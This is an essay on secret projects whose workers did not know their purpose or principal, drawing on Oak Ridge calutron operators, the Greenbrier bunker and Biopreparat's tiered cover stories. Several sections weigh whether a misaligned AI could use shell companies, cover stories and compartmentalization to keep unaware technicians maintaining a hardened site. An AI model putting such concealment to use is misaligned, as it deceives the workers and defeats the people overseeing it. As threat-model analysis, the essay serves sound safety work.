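# Workforces kept unaware of their facility's true purpose, and whether a misaligned AI could rely on one

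## What a worker can be kept from knowing

Governments and companies have sometimes employed large workforces without most of the employees knowing the project's purpose or real owner. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran it from 1942, almost entirely under General Leslie Groves, at three main sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants separated out the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs; Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium; and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapons. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret personnel report to give a peak of 125,310 employees and a total of about 610,000 hires through 1946. He estimates that around half a million of those hires came before the war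 ended, though some people may have been hired more than once. The historian Alexandra Levy says in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* that most of the workers did not know the goal was a new type of bomb. Such workforces are relevant to whether an AI system acting against its developers' intentions could get people to keep its hardware running without their knowing whom they worked for.

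Patricia Hansard was about eighteen and just out of high school when she went to a hiring office in Knoxville in the summer of 1943. After a clearance process of three or four weeks, she started work at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where machines called calutrons used a magnetic field to separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Patricia Hansard’s Interview*, recorded in 1965, she compares her control panel to a big switchboard with knobs. She read some meters every half hour and others every hour, wrote the figures on a clipboard, and turned the knobs until the readings were right. She also learned to run the vacuum system on the floor below. By the end she could do any job in those rooms and had watched the operation from beginning to end.

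She knew that the work was secret and that it mattered to the war, because the recruiters said so, and she shared her shifts with soldiers. She also knew who employed her. Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Calutron Girls* explains that Tennessee Eastman, which recruited the operators, was a private company under contract to the federal government. She did not know that the machinery was enriching uranium for an atomic bomb. She dropped the iron she was using when she heard that on the radio in August 1945.

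### Four kinds of ignorance

Hansard did not know what she was working on, but that can mean several things. A worker may not know what her own task does, what the site makes, what the product is for, or who the principal is. The principal is the person, body or system whose aims the work serves, regardless of who the employer is on paper. A worker can lack any one of these pieces of knowledge and have some or all of the others.

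Gladys Owens, another Y-12 operator, is the clearest case of someone who did not know what her task did. She recalled that on the last day of training a man in a suit told the women, "We can only tell you how to do it." Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940* reports that she returned to the plant in 2004, nearly sixty years later, and the Y-12 historian Ray Smith explained that her knobs had controlled the electrical current that separated the uranium. She told him she still didn't know what she had been doing.

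Gladys Evans got much closer to the product and still could not identify it. Before she moved to the control panels, she worked in the records office, where she added up the day's production on a mechanical calculator without knowing what she was counting. Towards the end of the war, her supervisors let the operators see the process itself. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Gladys Evans’ Interview*, recorded in 2005, she remembers climbing some stairs, looking through a little window and seeing a ray, a mist something like a rainbow. She looked for an object, but there wasn't one. A project can keep its workers ignorant of the product without keeping them away from it. Evans saw the product and Hansard had followed the whole process through, but neither knew enough physics to understand it.

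A worker can also know the product without knowing its use, or know something about the use without knowing the product. When the news came out, Evans learned that she had helped to make an atomic bomb, but she did not know what an atomic bomb was and at first took it for another bomb like the ones that had been falling all through the war. Owens learned something about the use but not what the product was. The man in the suit would not name it, but he told the trainees that if the enemy got it first, "God help us." From that they could gather that both sides wanted it and that it could decide the war.

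These women correctly believed that they were working for the American war effort. For Evans, this was the reason to take the job. She had worked in a hardware store whose owner displayed photographs of local servicemen in the window, and when one of them died she had to take the picture out and hand it to his family. The Army deliberately appealed to such feelings. According to its internal history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the reasons for keeping quiet were largely "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the value of surprise. Security officials had few facts to offer, so they asked workers to take the need for secrecy on faith. That was reasonable to ask of someone who knew which side she was on, but it is much less clear that it would have worked on someone who didn't.

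Employees of a secretly owned firm can understand their task, the product and what the customers want it for, and be wrong only about whom the business ultimately serves. Engineers at Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, knew their product in detail, but most of the staff did not know that American and West German intelligence services owned the company.

### The terms

An unaware worker is someone who does real work for a project without knowing its purpose, its principal, or both. The methods that keep workers unaware have names that people tend to use loosely.

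Compartmentalization means giving each person only the information their own task requires. The Manhattan Project's regulations required managers to organize employees into small teams, each working on its own phase of the job, and barred employees from inspecting or discussing other teams' work. The project also divided the blueprints of its production plants so that no one recipient could tell much about the whole, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and thought it also made people work better, which many of his scientists disputed. It also limited how much departing workers could reveal, which mattered because turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20 percent a month, according to Wellerstein.

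Need to know is the rule that people may see a secret only if their task requires it; rank or trustworthiness alone is not enough. In a project that has compartmentalized its information, it is the test for anyone who asks to see more. A United States government briefing booklet, which The Black Vault reproduces, lists it as the last of three requirements for access to classified information. Groves applied the rule to everyone, including members of Congress. When the project needed at least \$600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, the Secretary of War and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944, and a few senators that June. Those leaders kept nearly all the other members ignorant, so even legislators served the project without knowing what it was, and most accepted this without protest.

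The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked under the same rule. siginthistorian (2022), a blog on the history of signals intelligence, recounts that the senior security officer, Henry Hayward, used to tell new arrivals that secrets they did not need were an unnecessary burden, and that "someone else's secret is never quite so secret as one's own." The second argument is better because it applies even to loyal staff, who may be less careful with other people's secrets than with their own.

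A cover story, which Soviet usage called a legend, is a false account of what a site does or who runs it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Operating Oak Ridge’s “Calutrons”* (2007), the engineer Theodore Rockwell recalls that operators at Y-12 were told their product was "some sort of catalyst" that the war effort badly needed. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* says instead that administrators gave the women no clue at all, which fits what Owens remembered. But the official history also reports that project officials made up a plausible and misleading explanation for workers at Y-12, and Rockwell was there. Some groups of trainees probably got the cover story and others got a refusal, so "no clue at all" looks too strong as a general statement. The difference matters because a worker who is refused an explanation knows that she lacks one, whereas a worker given a false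 explanation may stop looking for the truth.

A front organization is a real or nominal employer that hides the principal behind it, as Crypto AG did. The closest thing to one in the Manhattan Project was the Kellex Corporation, which the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg set up as a separate entity to keep its wartime work secret, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan, NY*. But Kellex does not seem to have misled its staff about which country they were working for.

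The informed layer consists of the people who know the facility's purpose and who direct, supply and correct those who do not. At Los Alamos it included the senior scientists, who discussed the bomb at weekly colloquia. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on these meetings, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes such openness as an exception confined to the laboratory. Openness had limits even there. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein presents a memo in which Oppenheimer seeks a compromise between the free exchange that most of the scientists wanted and the strict compartmentalization that Groves demanded. Hansard, an operator at Oak Ridge, guessed that ten or twelve people there knew the truth. However few they were, the plant could not have run without them. When a machine drifted out of range and the operator could not bring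 it back, she called a supervisor, who worked under someone who understood what the machine was for.

The Soviet atomic project was of comparable size, and Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 people. Its most sensitive work went on in closed cities, settlements with restricted entry that the state built around secret plants and laboratories and left off public maps. Sarov, where Soviet physicists designed their first bomb, was called Arzamas-16 for decades. Residents might know very little about what went on behind the inner fence, but like the women at Y-12, they had every reason to know which country they were working for.

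### The question about AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and lawful operators did not intend. It would still run on physical machines that people could switch off. A hardened site, meaning a facility built to withstand attack, such as a bunker or a buried data center, would make those machines harder to reach, but the site would still need maintenance. Pumps leak, switchgear fails, cooling systems clog, and somebody has to take delivery of fuel and spare parts. As long as robots cannot replace the electricians, mechanics and technicians who do this work, an AI sheltering there would need people who were willing, coerced or unaware.

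Could a misaligned AI staff a hardened site with people who do not know whom they serve? Willing helpers and coerced workers would both know. There may not be many willing helpers with the right trades, and coerced workers have every reason to sabotage the site or call for help. Unaware workers would turn up for ordinary wages and do an honest job. They are therefore the most attractive of the three to the AI, and the history of secret projects seems at first to show that hundreds of thousands of them can be recruited.

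Oak Ridge is an imperfect guide here because the historical cases mostly concern hidden purposes, while the AI question mostly concerns a hidden principal. An electrician in a buried data center has to understand his task to do it properly and safely, and he will know that the site houses computers. He may well not know what the computers are running, but technicians who look after machines for paying customers often don't know either, and don't find that suspicious. He must be kept from learning that his instructions come from an AI and that the company on his contract is a shell around it. His position is much closer to that of the engineer at Crypto AG than to Patricia Hansard's.

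It is also harder to withhold the principal's identity than the product's purpose without lying. Hansard could accept "we can't tell you" about the product because she already knew whose side she was on. Few people would take a job if nobody could tell them who was hiring. They would have to be given a false answer, and it would have to remain believable through paydays, tax forms, accidents and relatives' questions for as long as the site was in use.

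Groves wanted to keep the bomb secret from Germany and Japan, and his workers were a risk because they might talk. A worker who learned the truth in 1944 would most likely have gone on reading her meters. A misaligned AI, by contrast, would have to keep the secret from the workers themselves, since a technician who learned the truth would have good reason to quit, or to cut the power before leaving.

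An AI would find the informed layer harder to reproduce than any of this. At Oak Ridge, that layer was made up of people who shared the project's aim and could walk the floor and talk to foremen in person. An AI might try to do their job itself through messages, work orders and calls, and then it would not need to trust a human with the secret. But if the job needed someone on site who knew the real purpose, the AI would again have to look for willing accomplices, and any of them could expose it.

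## How Oak Ridge split the work so operators did not need to understand it

A calutron sorts uranium atoms by weight. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form the bomb needed, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two react almost identically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. But an atom of uranium-235 is a little over 1 percent lighter, so a magnetic field bends its path more sharply. Building a machine that could use this difference on an industrial scale took some of the best physicists in the country. By the National Park Service's count, about 10,000 young women then ran the machines, many of them just out of high school.

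### Inside the calutron

Workers loaded each machine with uranium tetrachloride, a uranium salt, and pumped nearly all the air out of its tank. Heaters vaporized the salt, and a stream of electrons knocked electrons off the uranium. A high voltage pulled the resulting positive ions out through a slit, and a magnetic field bent their path into a semicircle. At the far end, the lighter ions entered one graphite pocket and the heavier ions entered another beside it.

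Parkins (2005), in *The Uranium Bomb, the Calutron, and the Space-Charge Problem*, gives the equations that determine the path. He was one of the physicists who developed the machine at Berkeley. An ion with mass $m$ and charge $q$ that crosses a voltage $V$ gains energy $qV$, so $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = qV$, where $v$ is its speed. In a magnetic field $B$ the ion travels in a circle whose radius $r$ satisfies $mv = qBr$. Eliminating the speed leaves

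$$r = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\frac{2mV}{q}}$$

Parkins uses 35,000 volts and a field of 3,500 gauss (0.35 tesla) in one example. With those values, a uranium-238 ion follows a circle with a radius of about 119 centimeters (47 inches). In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Martin Skinner's Interview*, Skinner, an Army electrical mechanic at Y-12, remembers a similar figure of 48 inches for the larger calutrons.

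All the ions cross the same voltage and the same field, so only their masses affect the size of their circles. The square root of 238/235 is about 1.0064, so the heavier ion's circle is 0.64 percent wider. At a radius of 48 inches, the radii differ by 0.78 centimeters. After half a turn the ions land a full diameter from where they started, which doubles the gap to roughly 1.5 centimeters. In the smaller calutrons, with a radius of 24 inches, the gap was half that.

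The radius also depends on the voltage and the magnetic field, so the machine was very sensitive to changes in either. A voltage drop of 1.3 percent, about 440 volts in 35,000, would make the uranium-238 land where the uranium-235 should have gone, as would a 0.6 percent rise in the field. In practice a much smaller drift would spoil the product, because the beams were blurred and natural uranium has nearly 140 heavy atoms for every light one.

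The beam also needed some gas left in the tank. Parkins and his colleagues found that the beam knocked electrons off this gas, and that these electrons neutralized the beam. Physicists in 1940 had expected the ions to repel one another and blow an intense beam apart. At half the right pressure, the beam became unstable and tended to spark. Even at the right pressure, the gas scattered some heavy ions into the wrong pocket, so the designers settled for two stages. Large "Alpha" calutrons raised the uranium-235 content to about 15 percent, as Skinner remembers it, and smaller "Beta" calutrons raised it to as much as 90 percent, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*.

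### Needles and knobs

Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who invented the calutron, assumed that only people like his own staff, who adjusted the machines constantly, could run it. According to William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived at Y-12 in October 1943 and later became Oak Ridge's official historian, Lawrence told Groves that he did not know where they would find enough PhDs. Tennessee Eastman, which ran the plant, wanted to operate it as a factory. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox says the company's people drew a red line on each meter with a grease pencil and told the operator which knob would bring the needle up to it. A manual for physicists, he says, would have given interdependent ranges of kilovolts and microamps.

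Ruth Huddleston, who had taught school and worked in a hosiery mill before she came to Y-12, learned the job in similar terms. She explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ruth Huddleston's Interview* that she had to bring a needle back if it went too far right or left. If she couldn't, she called a supervisor, and sometimes they had to shut the machine down.

Gladys Evans found that the job took more skill than that. She told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that she watched four or six gauges and tried to inch a needle as high as it would go, because a higher reading meant more production. If she pushed too far, the machine cut out. She could usually get it running again within five minutes, but a blue high-voltage warning light would bring the foreman and the shift supervisor. An operator who had slept badly could leave the needle at a safe, low level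 for the whole shift. To catch this, a troubleshooter watched the machines, and operators recorded their production every hour for the records office to add up.

Besides holding needles on red lines, the women looked for the best setting by trial. They could do this without knowing the theory because the meter showed the effect of each small turn of the knob. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's oral history, the Oak Ridge engineer Theodore Rockwell compares them to a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune an old Model T by touch.

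The needle was still only an indirect measure of the product. An electrical meter measures charge, and a heavy ion that has strayed into the wrong pocket carries as much charge as a light one. An operator could therefore have a high reading and a poor product with no sign of the problem on her panel. Someone else had to test the uranium and decide where the needles should be.

The training taught very little about the machine. Patricia Hansard told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that she spent about a week on aptitude tests, such as matching things, before an instructor showed her the building and the work. Evans and the other trainees waited in a room they called the Bullpen, where staff gave them small tests and talked mostly about security. In 2004, Gladys Owens asked the historian Ray Smith to show her what her job had been, though she did know that the magnets would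 pull the bobby pins out of her hair and stick them to the walls.

### The contest with the scientists

The operators also seem to have produced more than the scientists did. Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they had worked out how to operate it, then handed it over to Tennessee Eastman. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025), which draws on a newspaper series by Nichols's grandniece and Ray Smith, gives the account of Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw production at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Once several units were running, he told Lawrence that the women operating them were outproducing Lawrence's PhDs. Lawrence thought he was crazy, but they checked and Nichols was right. Lawrence said his men weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still produced more.

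In Wilcox's neater version, the physicists and the company were still arguing about who could run the machines, and they agreed to settle it with a test. The best physicists would run five calutrons for a week, high-school girls would run another five with lines marked on the meters, and they would compare how much material each group produced. The girls won easily, so the company hired young women as operators.

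The order of events in Wilcox's version is hard to accept. Hansard remembered starting at Y-12 in the summer of 1943, and Wilcox dates the first production calutron to that November. If both are right, the company was hiring young women before it had a production calutron for them to compete on. Wilcox was also a chemist in another part of the plant and does not claim to have watched the contest, whereas Nichols says he started it. But Nichols's account flatters him, because in it he wins an argument with a Nobel laureate. Neither man gives a date for the contest or an output figure for either side.

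The evidence for the formal contest is therefore thin and comes mostly from Nichols. The claim that the operators were better at the job is much easier to believe. Parkins does not mention a contest, but he writes that women with no scientific understanding became much better operators than the laboratory's own people. He was one of those people, and he seems unlikely to have been flattering the women, since he made condescending remarks about their accents. Rockwell remembers PhDs who stopped at a panel to improve the settings and made the output worse, and the operator had to take over again. Skinner, who answered the operators' calls for repairs, thought the women were more patient and that men tended to jerk the controls.

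The usual explanation comes from the Energy Department, which now owns the site. In *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"*, Lantero (2018) writes that the scientists were too concerned with working out what had gone wrong, while the women alerted their supervisors and had a better touch on the dials. Nichols likewise says the women had trained "like soldiers" and the scientists could not resist investigating even minor fluctuations.

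This is plausible, but it makes the comparison weaker evidence that ignorance helped. A woman who called her supervisor passed the problem to someone who knew more and went back to watching her needles, so her output depended partly on his work. The scientists were probably doing both jobs at once. A week's production also mostly measures the operator's job. Stopping to look for causes, as the scientists did, would reduce output that week and might increase it only much later, when somebody used what they had learned to improve the machines.

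### Who had to know more

Some supervisors had come from the laboratory. Donald Ross worked on the project at Berkeley before Tennessee Eastman employed him to supervise operators at Y-12, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Donald Ross*. Supervisors like him brought the physicists' knowledge to the factory floor, so operators could draw on it without having to learn it themselves.

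The chemists had to know that they were working with uranium, because they had to study its chemistry and separate it from other metals. When Wilcox reported to Eastman Kodak's laboratories in Rochester in May 1943, a vice president told him and a colleague the name of the element once, and warned them that they would lose their jobs and might go to prison if anyone heard them repeat it. From then on they called it Tuballoy, gave it the symbol T, and renamed its compounds to match. There were no textbooks on uranium chemistry, so the recruits spent the summer working it out for themselves. At Y-12, crews washed uranium off the tank walls with acid, and the chemists had to separate it from iron, copper, nickel and other metals and turn it back into pure tetrachloride for the Beta machines.

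The physicists had their own code, in which "P" meant uranium-235 and "Q" meant uranium-238. Parkins explains that P stood for "precious" and Q for a misspelling of "crap." An outsider would not have understood the teletype messages between Berkeley and Oak Ridge. The code let informed people label bottles and send messages in a plant full of people who were not supposed to find out, whereas the red lines kept the operators who used them ignorant.

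Designers could often work from a narrow specification. An engineer named Wheatley told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he was one of about twenty people who designed equipment for the Beta process, and that his own job was essentially to design and improve valves. The people who designed the buildings knew even less about what would go inside. According to Wilcox, somebody asked Lawrence's laboratory how big the machines would be and learned that they would probably be no bigger than the cyclotron stood on its end. The engineers drew up a building 425 feet long with plenty of space, and the machines fitted when they arrived.

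### How many people knew

Estimates of how many people knew depend on what counts as knowing. Phelan (2015), in PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, quotes a 1945 Life magazine article's guess that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms, and that no more than a few dozen in the whole country knew the project's full meaning.

The two local historians' figures do not agree. Smith thinks only about 100 of the more than 22,000 people at Y-12, the chemists, would have known they were working with uranium. Wilcox says 73,000 of the 75,000 people in Oak Ridge had no idea what was going on, which leaves about 2,000 who had some idea. Neither explains how he arrived at his figure.

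Smith's number looks too low. About fifty other new graduates went to Rochester with Wilcox to learn uranium chemistry, and they were only one intake for one part of the plant. Smith also leaves out the Berkeley physicists who started up the calutrons. If Wilcox is roughly right about Oak Ridge, Life's figure of a thousand is also too low, because Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos had their own informed scientists. Los Alamos alone had a laboratory full of scientists designing the bomb, so the figure of a few dozen can be right only if "full meaning" includes the whole program, with all its sites and the plans for using the bomb.

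The errors do not change the proportions much. Smith's figure is about half a percent of the Y-12 workforce, and Wilcox's is less than 3 percent of the town. Life's figure of a thousand would be under 1 percent of the project's peak employment. A project of this kind could apparently run with only a few informed people in every hundred, although these figures reveal little about how many of those few were necessary.

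### Running a machine and finding out what is wrong with it

Operators could do their job only after other people had made the process steady. Until then, no one knew what normal running looked like, so no one could have drawn a useful red line on a meter. The builders had skipped a pilot plant to save time, and the first Alpha calutrons shorted out almost as soon as they started because rust and sediment had got into the oil that cooled the magnet coils. The project shipped the coils back to the manufacturer in Milwaukee and lost four months. In the next version, the porcelain insulators that held up the ion source kept failing until the plant got better porcelain.

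Once the machines ran normally, an operator needed a reading that showed whether she was doing well and someone to call when the machine went wrong. With both, she could do the job for two years without learning what the work was. If she had lacked either, she would have needed some of the physics herself, to judge her own results or to get the machine running again.

Fault-finding is harder to separate from understanding, because several faults can produce the same meter reading and a repairman needs some idea of how the parts affect one another to tell which fault he has. Skinner had studied chemical engineering before the Army sent him to Y-12. He trained for about two weeks on a dummy cubicle (the cabinet that held a calutron's electrical equipment), and then he and a partner looked after thirty-six real ones. When an operator called, they had to work out what had failed, open the cabinet,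 and use a grounding hook to drain leftover charge from equipment that ran at up to 40,000 volts. After a while he recognized many faults by their symptoms. The most common was a burned-out mercury lamp behind a metal shield, and he invented a clip that made the shield quicker to remove.

Only familiar faults can thus become almost as routine as reading a meter. Skinner also learned more from working on the machines than his job required. When asked whether he understood everything that happened at Y-12, he answered "Pretty much so," because the Alpha and Beta equipment was so similar. But he did not know what was going on in the other half of his own building.

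A mechanic needed to know how the equipment worked, but not what it was for. He could trace a short circuit without having heard of an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1945 the chemists wanted to recover the last milligrams of uranium from the cooling water on the roof of their building, and a maintenance man had to siphon it off. His hose kept sucking air, so he decided to dig a hollow in the gravel where the water would collect, as it did in the sump at his house, and he put his pick through the roof. Wilcox heard the women in the records office below start to scream as some 15,000 gallons came through the ceiling. Telling the man about uranium would not have prevented the accident, because what he lacked was knowledge of how the roof was built.

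It is hard to withhold a plant's purpose from whoever decides on a repair or improvement that involves a trade-off. That person can't use a target reading to decide whether to accept less pure uranium in return for more of it, or whether to stop a plant for a week to fix a fault that cuts its output by 5 percent. Oak Ridge, for example, used two stages of calutrons because of what the bomb's design required.

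In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Nichols describes how his brother-in-law, A. V. Peterson, coordinated the separation plants at Oak Ridge. Every week Peterson plotted the state of each plant and worked out where its partly enriched uranium should go next. One week his curves showed that extra Beta calutrons would do better than the planned final section of K-25, the plant that separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. Nichols thought the curves had to be wrong, and workers had already dug the hole for the new section. He took the curves to Percival Keith, the engineer in charge of K-25's design, who had them checked and told him a day later to build more Beta plants. Peterson could find the flaw in the plan only because he knew what every plant produced and what all of it was for.

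## Cover stories about what a site is for

Most of the women at Y-12 knew that somebody was keeping something from them. This did little harm at Oak Ridge, because people expect a country at war to have secret factories. Anyone could guess from the fence that the site had a secret, and a stranger who got no answer to his questions learned nothing more.

Other projects could not reveal even that. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and went on developing them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that officials classified this program more highly than the nuclear one because international law was about to forbid it, and that they could not acknowledge it in any way. A locked laboratory with no explanation would have led people to ask what it was for. The American government hid the bunker it built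 for Congress under a resort hotel in West Virginia because the bunker was safest if no enemy knew where to aim. Both governments wanted their sites to look as if they held no secret, or only a small and respectable one, so they had to invent explanations for them.

Maintaining a cover story about a site is harder than refusing to say what the site is for. If a guard says the building is a vaccine institute, anyone who knows about vaccine institutes can compare that claim with what they see, whereas "I can't tell you" gives them no claim to check.

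### What needs an explanation

A cover story has to explain what people can observe about a site. They notice the building first, including its size, its shape and how much concrete went into it. They also notice what the trucks bring. The story has to account for armed guards, since most ordinary businesses don't post them, and for signs of hazards such as protective suits, strange smells or an employee who falls ill. The site should also ship something out, or the story should explain why it doesn't.

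A cover story that deals well with one problem can fail on another. If the story is that the site is a warehouse, the neighbors will lose interest, but they may wonder about the guards. If the story is that the site does important defense work, the guards make sense, but everyone knows that the place is worth spying on.

A vaccine institute is a very good cover for a germ weapons laboratory because it also needs dangerous microbes, animals, sealed rooms and people who can grow bacteria, and a technician's infection would not seem suspicious. The story that some Y-12 trainees heard, about a catalyst for the war effort, was cruder. It explained the plant, the guards and the hurry, but not the magnets that pulled the bobby pins out of Gladys Owens's hair, though a trainee would have needed to know some chemistry to find that odd.

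How convincing the story must be also depends on who hears it. A supplier sees the orders and a neighbor sees the trucks, but employees see the inside every day for years and talk to one another. At the West Virginia bunker, the government avoided this problem in the easiest way, by not deceiving the employees.

### The bunker under the hotel

The Greenbrier was a working resort owned by the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway. According to The Vindicator's *Bunker spills secrets to public*, the railway's president received a two-sentence letter from the House and Senate requesting help on matters of vital importance to Congress, without further explanation. At the time, the hotel was adding guest rooms and wanted space for its diagnostic clinic. Builders constructed the new West Virginia Wing and the bunker beneath it together between 1959 and 1962, and PBS describes the wing as the bunker's cover.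 A hotel extension would explain the workmen, the noise and a lot of concrete, though perhaps not the 50,000 tons that the Federation of American Scientists reports. The chambers for the House and Senate were in the wing's "Exhibit Hall," which would not seem unusual in a conference hotel.

Once the builders had left, the bunker needed constant upkeep. The government created a company called Forsythe Associates, nominally based in Arlington, Virginia, to look after the resort's televisions, but its staff were government employees who kept the bunker ready. Wiper's *Codename Project Greek Island* puts the crew at 12 to 15 people. Television repair was a clever cover because a repairman can carry tools into any part of a hotel at any hour, and deliveries of electronics for the bunker's own television, radio and communications equipment would have looked normal.

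The crew did repair televisions. Paul Bugas, who ran the site from 1970 until it closed in 1995, was officially a regional director of Forsythe. CONELRAD (2010), a blog on Cold War history, reports that he and his staff spent a small part of their time working on the hotel's sets. They also fixed sets in hotel employees' homes. According to The Vindicator, a resort spokeswoman called them "great TV-repair guys," and employees still missed them after the truth came out.

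Some hotel staff had security clearances and helped, and a few politicians knew. The others saw only isolated clues. In KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011), the hotel's historian, Bob Conte, lists what had struck him before 1992. The hotel had far too many bathrooms, most of them for men. Gerald Ford and Hubert Humphrey had been frequent guests while they served in Congress. Television technicians worked at the hotel but were not its employees. Each clue has an innocent explanation, and someone who had never heard of the bunker had no reason to connect them.

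The cover story held for about thirty years, until Ted Gup described the bunker in The Washington Post on May 31, 1992. The government then gave up the site because its secret location had been one of its main defenses.

Forsythe's job was easier than it sounds because nobody ever fully activated the bunker, so it had no product and few hazards to explain away. More importantly, the people who maintained it knew what it was. The government used its own people instead of hiring local mechanics and telling them they were servicing the hotel's emergency generators, so the cover only had to satisfy outsiders. The Greenbrier is therefore good evidence that a dozen informed people can deceive a busy hotel for decades, but it provides no evidence that unaware workers can keep a bunker running.

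### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons program needed many more than a dozen people. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health and a new, nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. When the Soviet government ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, according to a University of Maryland book presentation (2013). Any cover story for these sites had to satisfy foreign governments, local officials and a large scientific staff at once.

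Officially, Biopreparat was a pharmaceutical agency. According to Zilinskas, a top-secret government edict in 1971 gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. He says a 1974 edict then set up a program to use biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. After that, a new microbiology institute had an obvious peaceful reason to exist. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind, and the civilian purpose was more than a pretense for some of its leading scientists, who by Zilinskas's account pushed the military uses of genetic engineering because that was the way to get the field established at all.

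The institutes took their real orders from the Fifteenth Directorate of the Ministry of Defense. Ken Alibek, an army colonel who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, describes the disguise in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). He never wore his uniform, and he carried two versions of his internal passport, one identifying him as a civilian employee and the other showing his rank. The headquarters occupied a mansion on a small Moscow street and was officially called the Main Directorate of the Council of Soviet Ministers, a name that didn't reveal its work. His driver, Slava, took him to army headquarters with two armed bodyguards and never heard what the meetings were about, though Alibek supposed that Slava drew his own conclusions.

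Alibek had little reason to make up the passports, but he is not reliable on everything. He writes that by the 1970s the program had adapted intercontinental missiles to carry disease agents, whereas Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead.

The institutes could cite civilian work as their purpose. One in Leningrad, under Vladimir Pasechnik, was nominally developing vaccines and new ways to protect crops, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Serguei Popov, a biochemist who went to work in 1976 at Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, spent his first years there learning to make artificial genes. He soon had a department of 50 or 60 people. He also ran a project on interferon, which his superiors hoped would become an antiviral drug for soldiers, so a researcher on that project was both developing a medicine and working for the military.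 Popov says it was hard to tell pure science from military science there.

Access to the weapons program required a special "F" clearance, which Zilinskas compares with the American clearance for the most sensitive intelligence. Very few officials had one in the early years. Even Biopreparat's managers never had clearances high enough to follow the top-level decisions. In an earlier article, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (2006), Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians who worked on the program's tasks did not know the tasks' ultimate purpose.

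### A story for each clearance

In a 2000 interview, reproduced on the blog jbmoore61 as *Interview with Serguei Popov* (2008), Popov described more than one "legend," or cover story. People at the lowest of at least four security levels were told the "open legend," that there was no biological weapons program and the institute did ordinary academic research. People at the next level were told the "closed legend," that there was a weapons program but it was strictly defensive. At the third level, which Popov reached early, people learned the true purpose of some programs. Documents at the fourth level explained how the programs fitted together. Popov read such documents on only one occasion, and he believed that the government had a still fuller account.

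Popov is one man remembering events from decades before, but Zilinskas's 2006 article, which draws on interviews with other Biopreparat scientists, supports the most important part of his account. It describes an elaborate system that gave every secret activity a peaceful or defensive explanation. A regional official who became curious about a local institute would hear that its work was defensive and therefore secret, which is Popov's closed legend, even though the official was an outsider. Which story people heard therefore seems to have depended on how much they had already noticed as well as on where they worked.

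The closed legend, that the institute does secret defensive work, gives people less reason to keep asking questions than the open legend of academic research, which leaves them wondering why the institute has guards. Secret defensive work explains the guards, the dangerous microbes and the refusal to say more, and a person told about it may feel he has been trusted with a secret. The treaty also permitted defensive work, so telling people this did not mean admitting to anything illegal.

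The defensive program, called Problem 5, was real. The anti-plague system, a network of public health institutes that watched for dangerous diseases, led it. Zilinskas reports that the anti-plague scientists, with the possible exception of some directors, knew nothing about Ferment, the offensive program against people. Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover story. The anti-plague researchers collected microbes on field expeditions and had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defense. They were protecting the country, as they believed, but they were also supplying a weapons program they had never heard of.

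Popov explains how people moved from one level to the next. New scientists at Vector could tell that something was going on, but nobody told them what their work was for. They became involved a step at a time, signing papers as they went, until they could no longer back out. A recruit who would have refused to make weapons on his first day might accept it after several years, when he had a department, a flat and a set of signed promises. Managers can thus use graded stories both to hide the truth from people who will never hear it and to delay telling others until they have more to lose by objecting.

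Workers who were told the truth were also given a justification. Every former weapons scientist whom Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for their 2012 history had attended KGB briefings, where officers said that the United States was running an offensive program and that the Soviet Union therefore had to have one. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but Popov believed it. In his interview attached to *Testimony of The Honorable Joseph Lieberman* (2004), he says that it was the official position and "no one doubted it," although he admits that he began to suspect otherwise on a visit to England in 1979.

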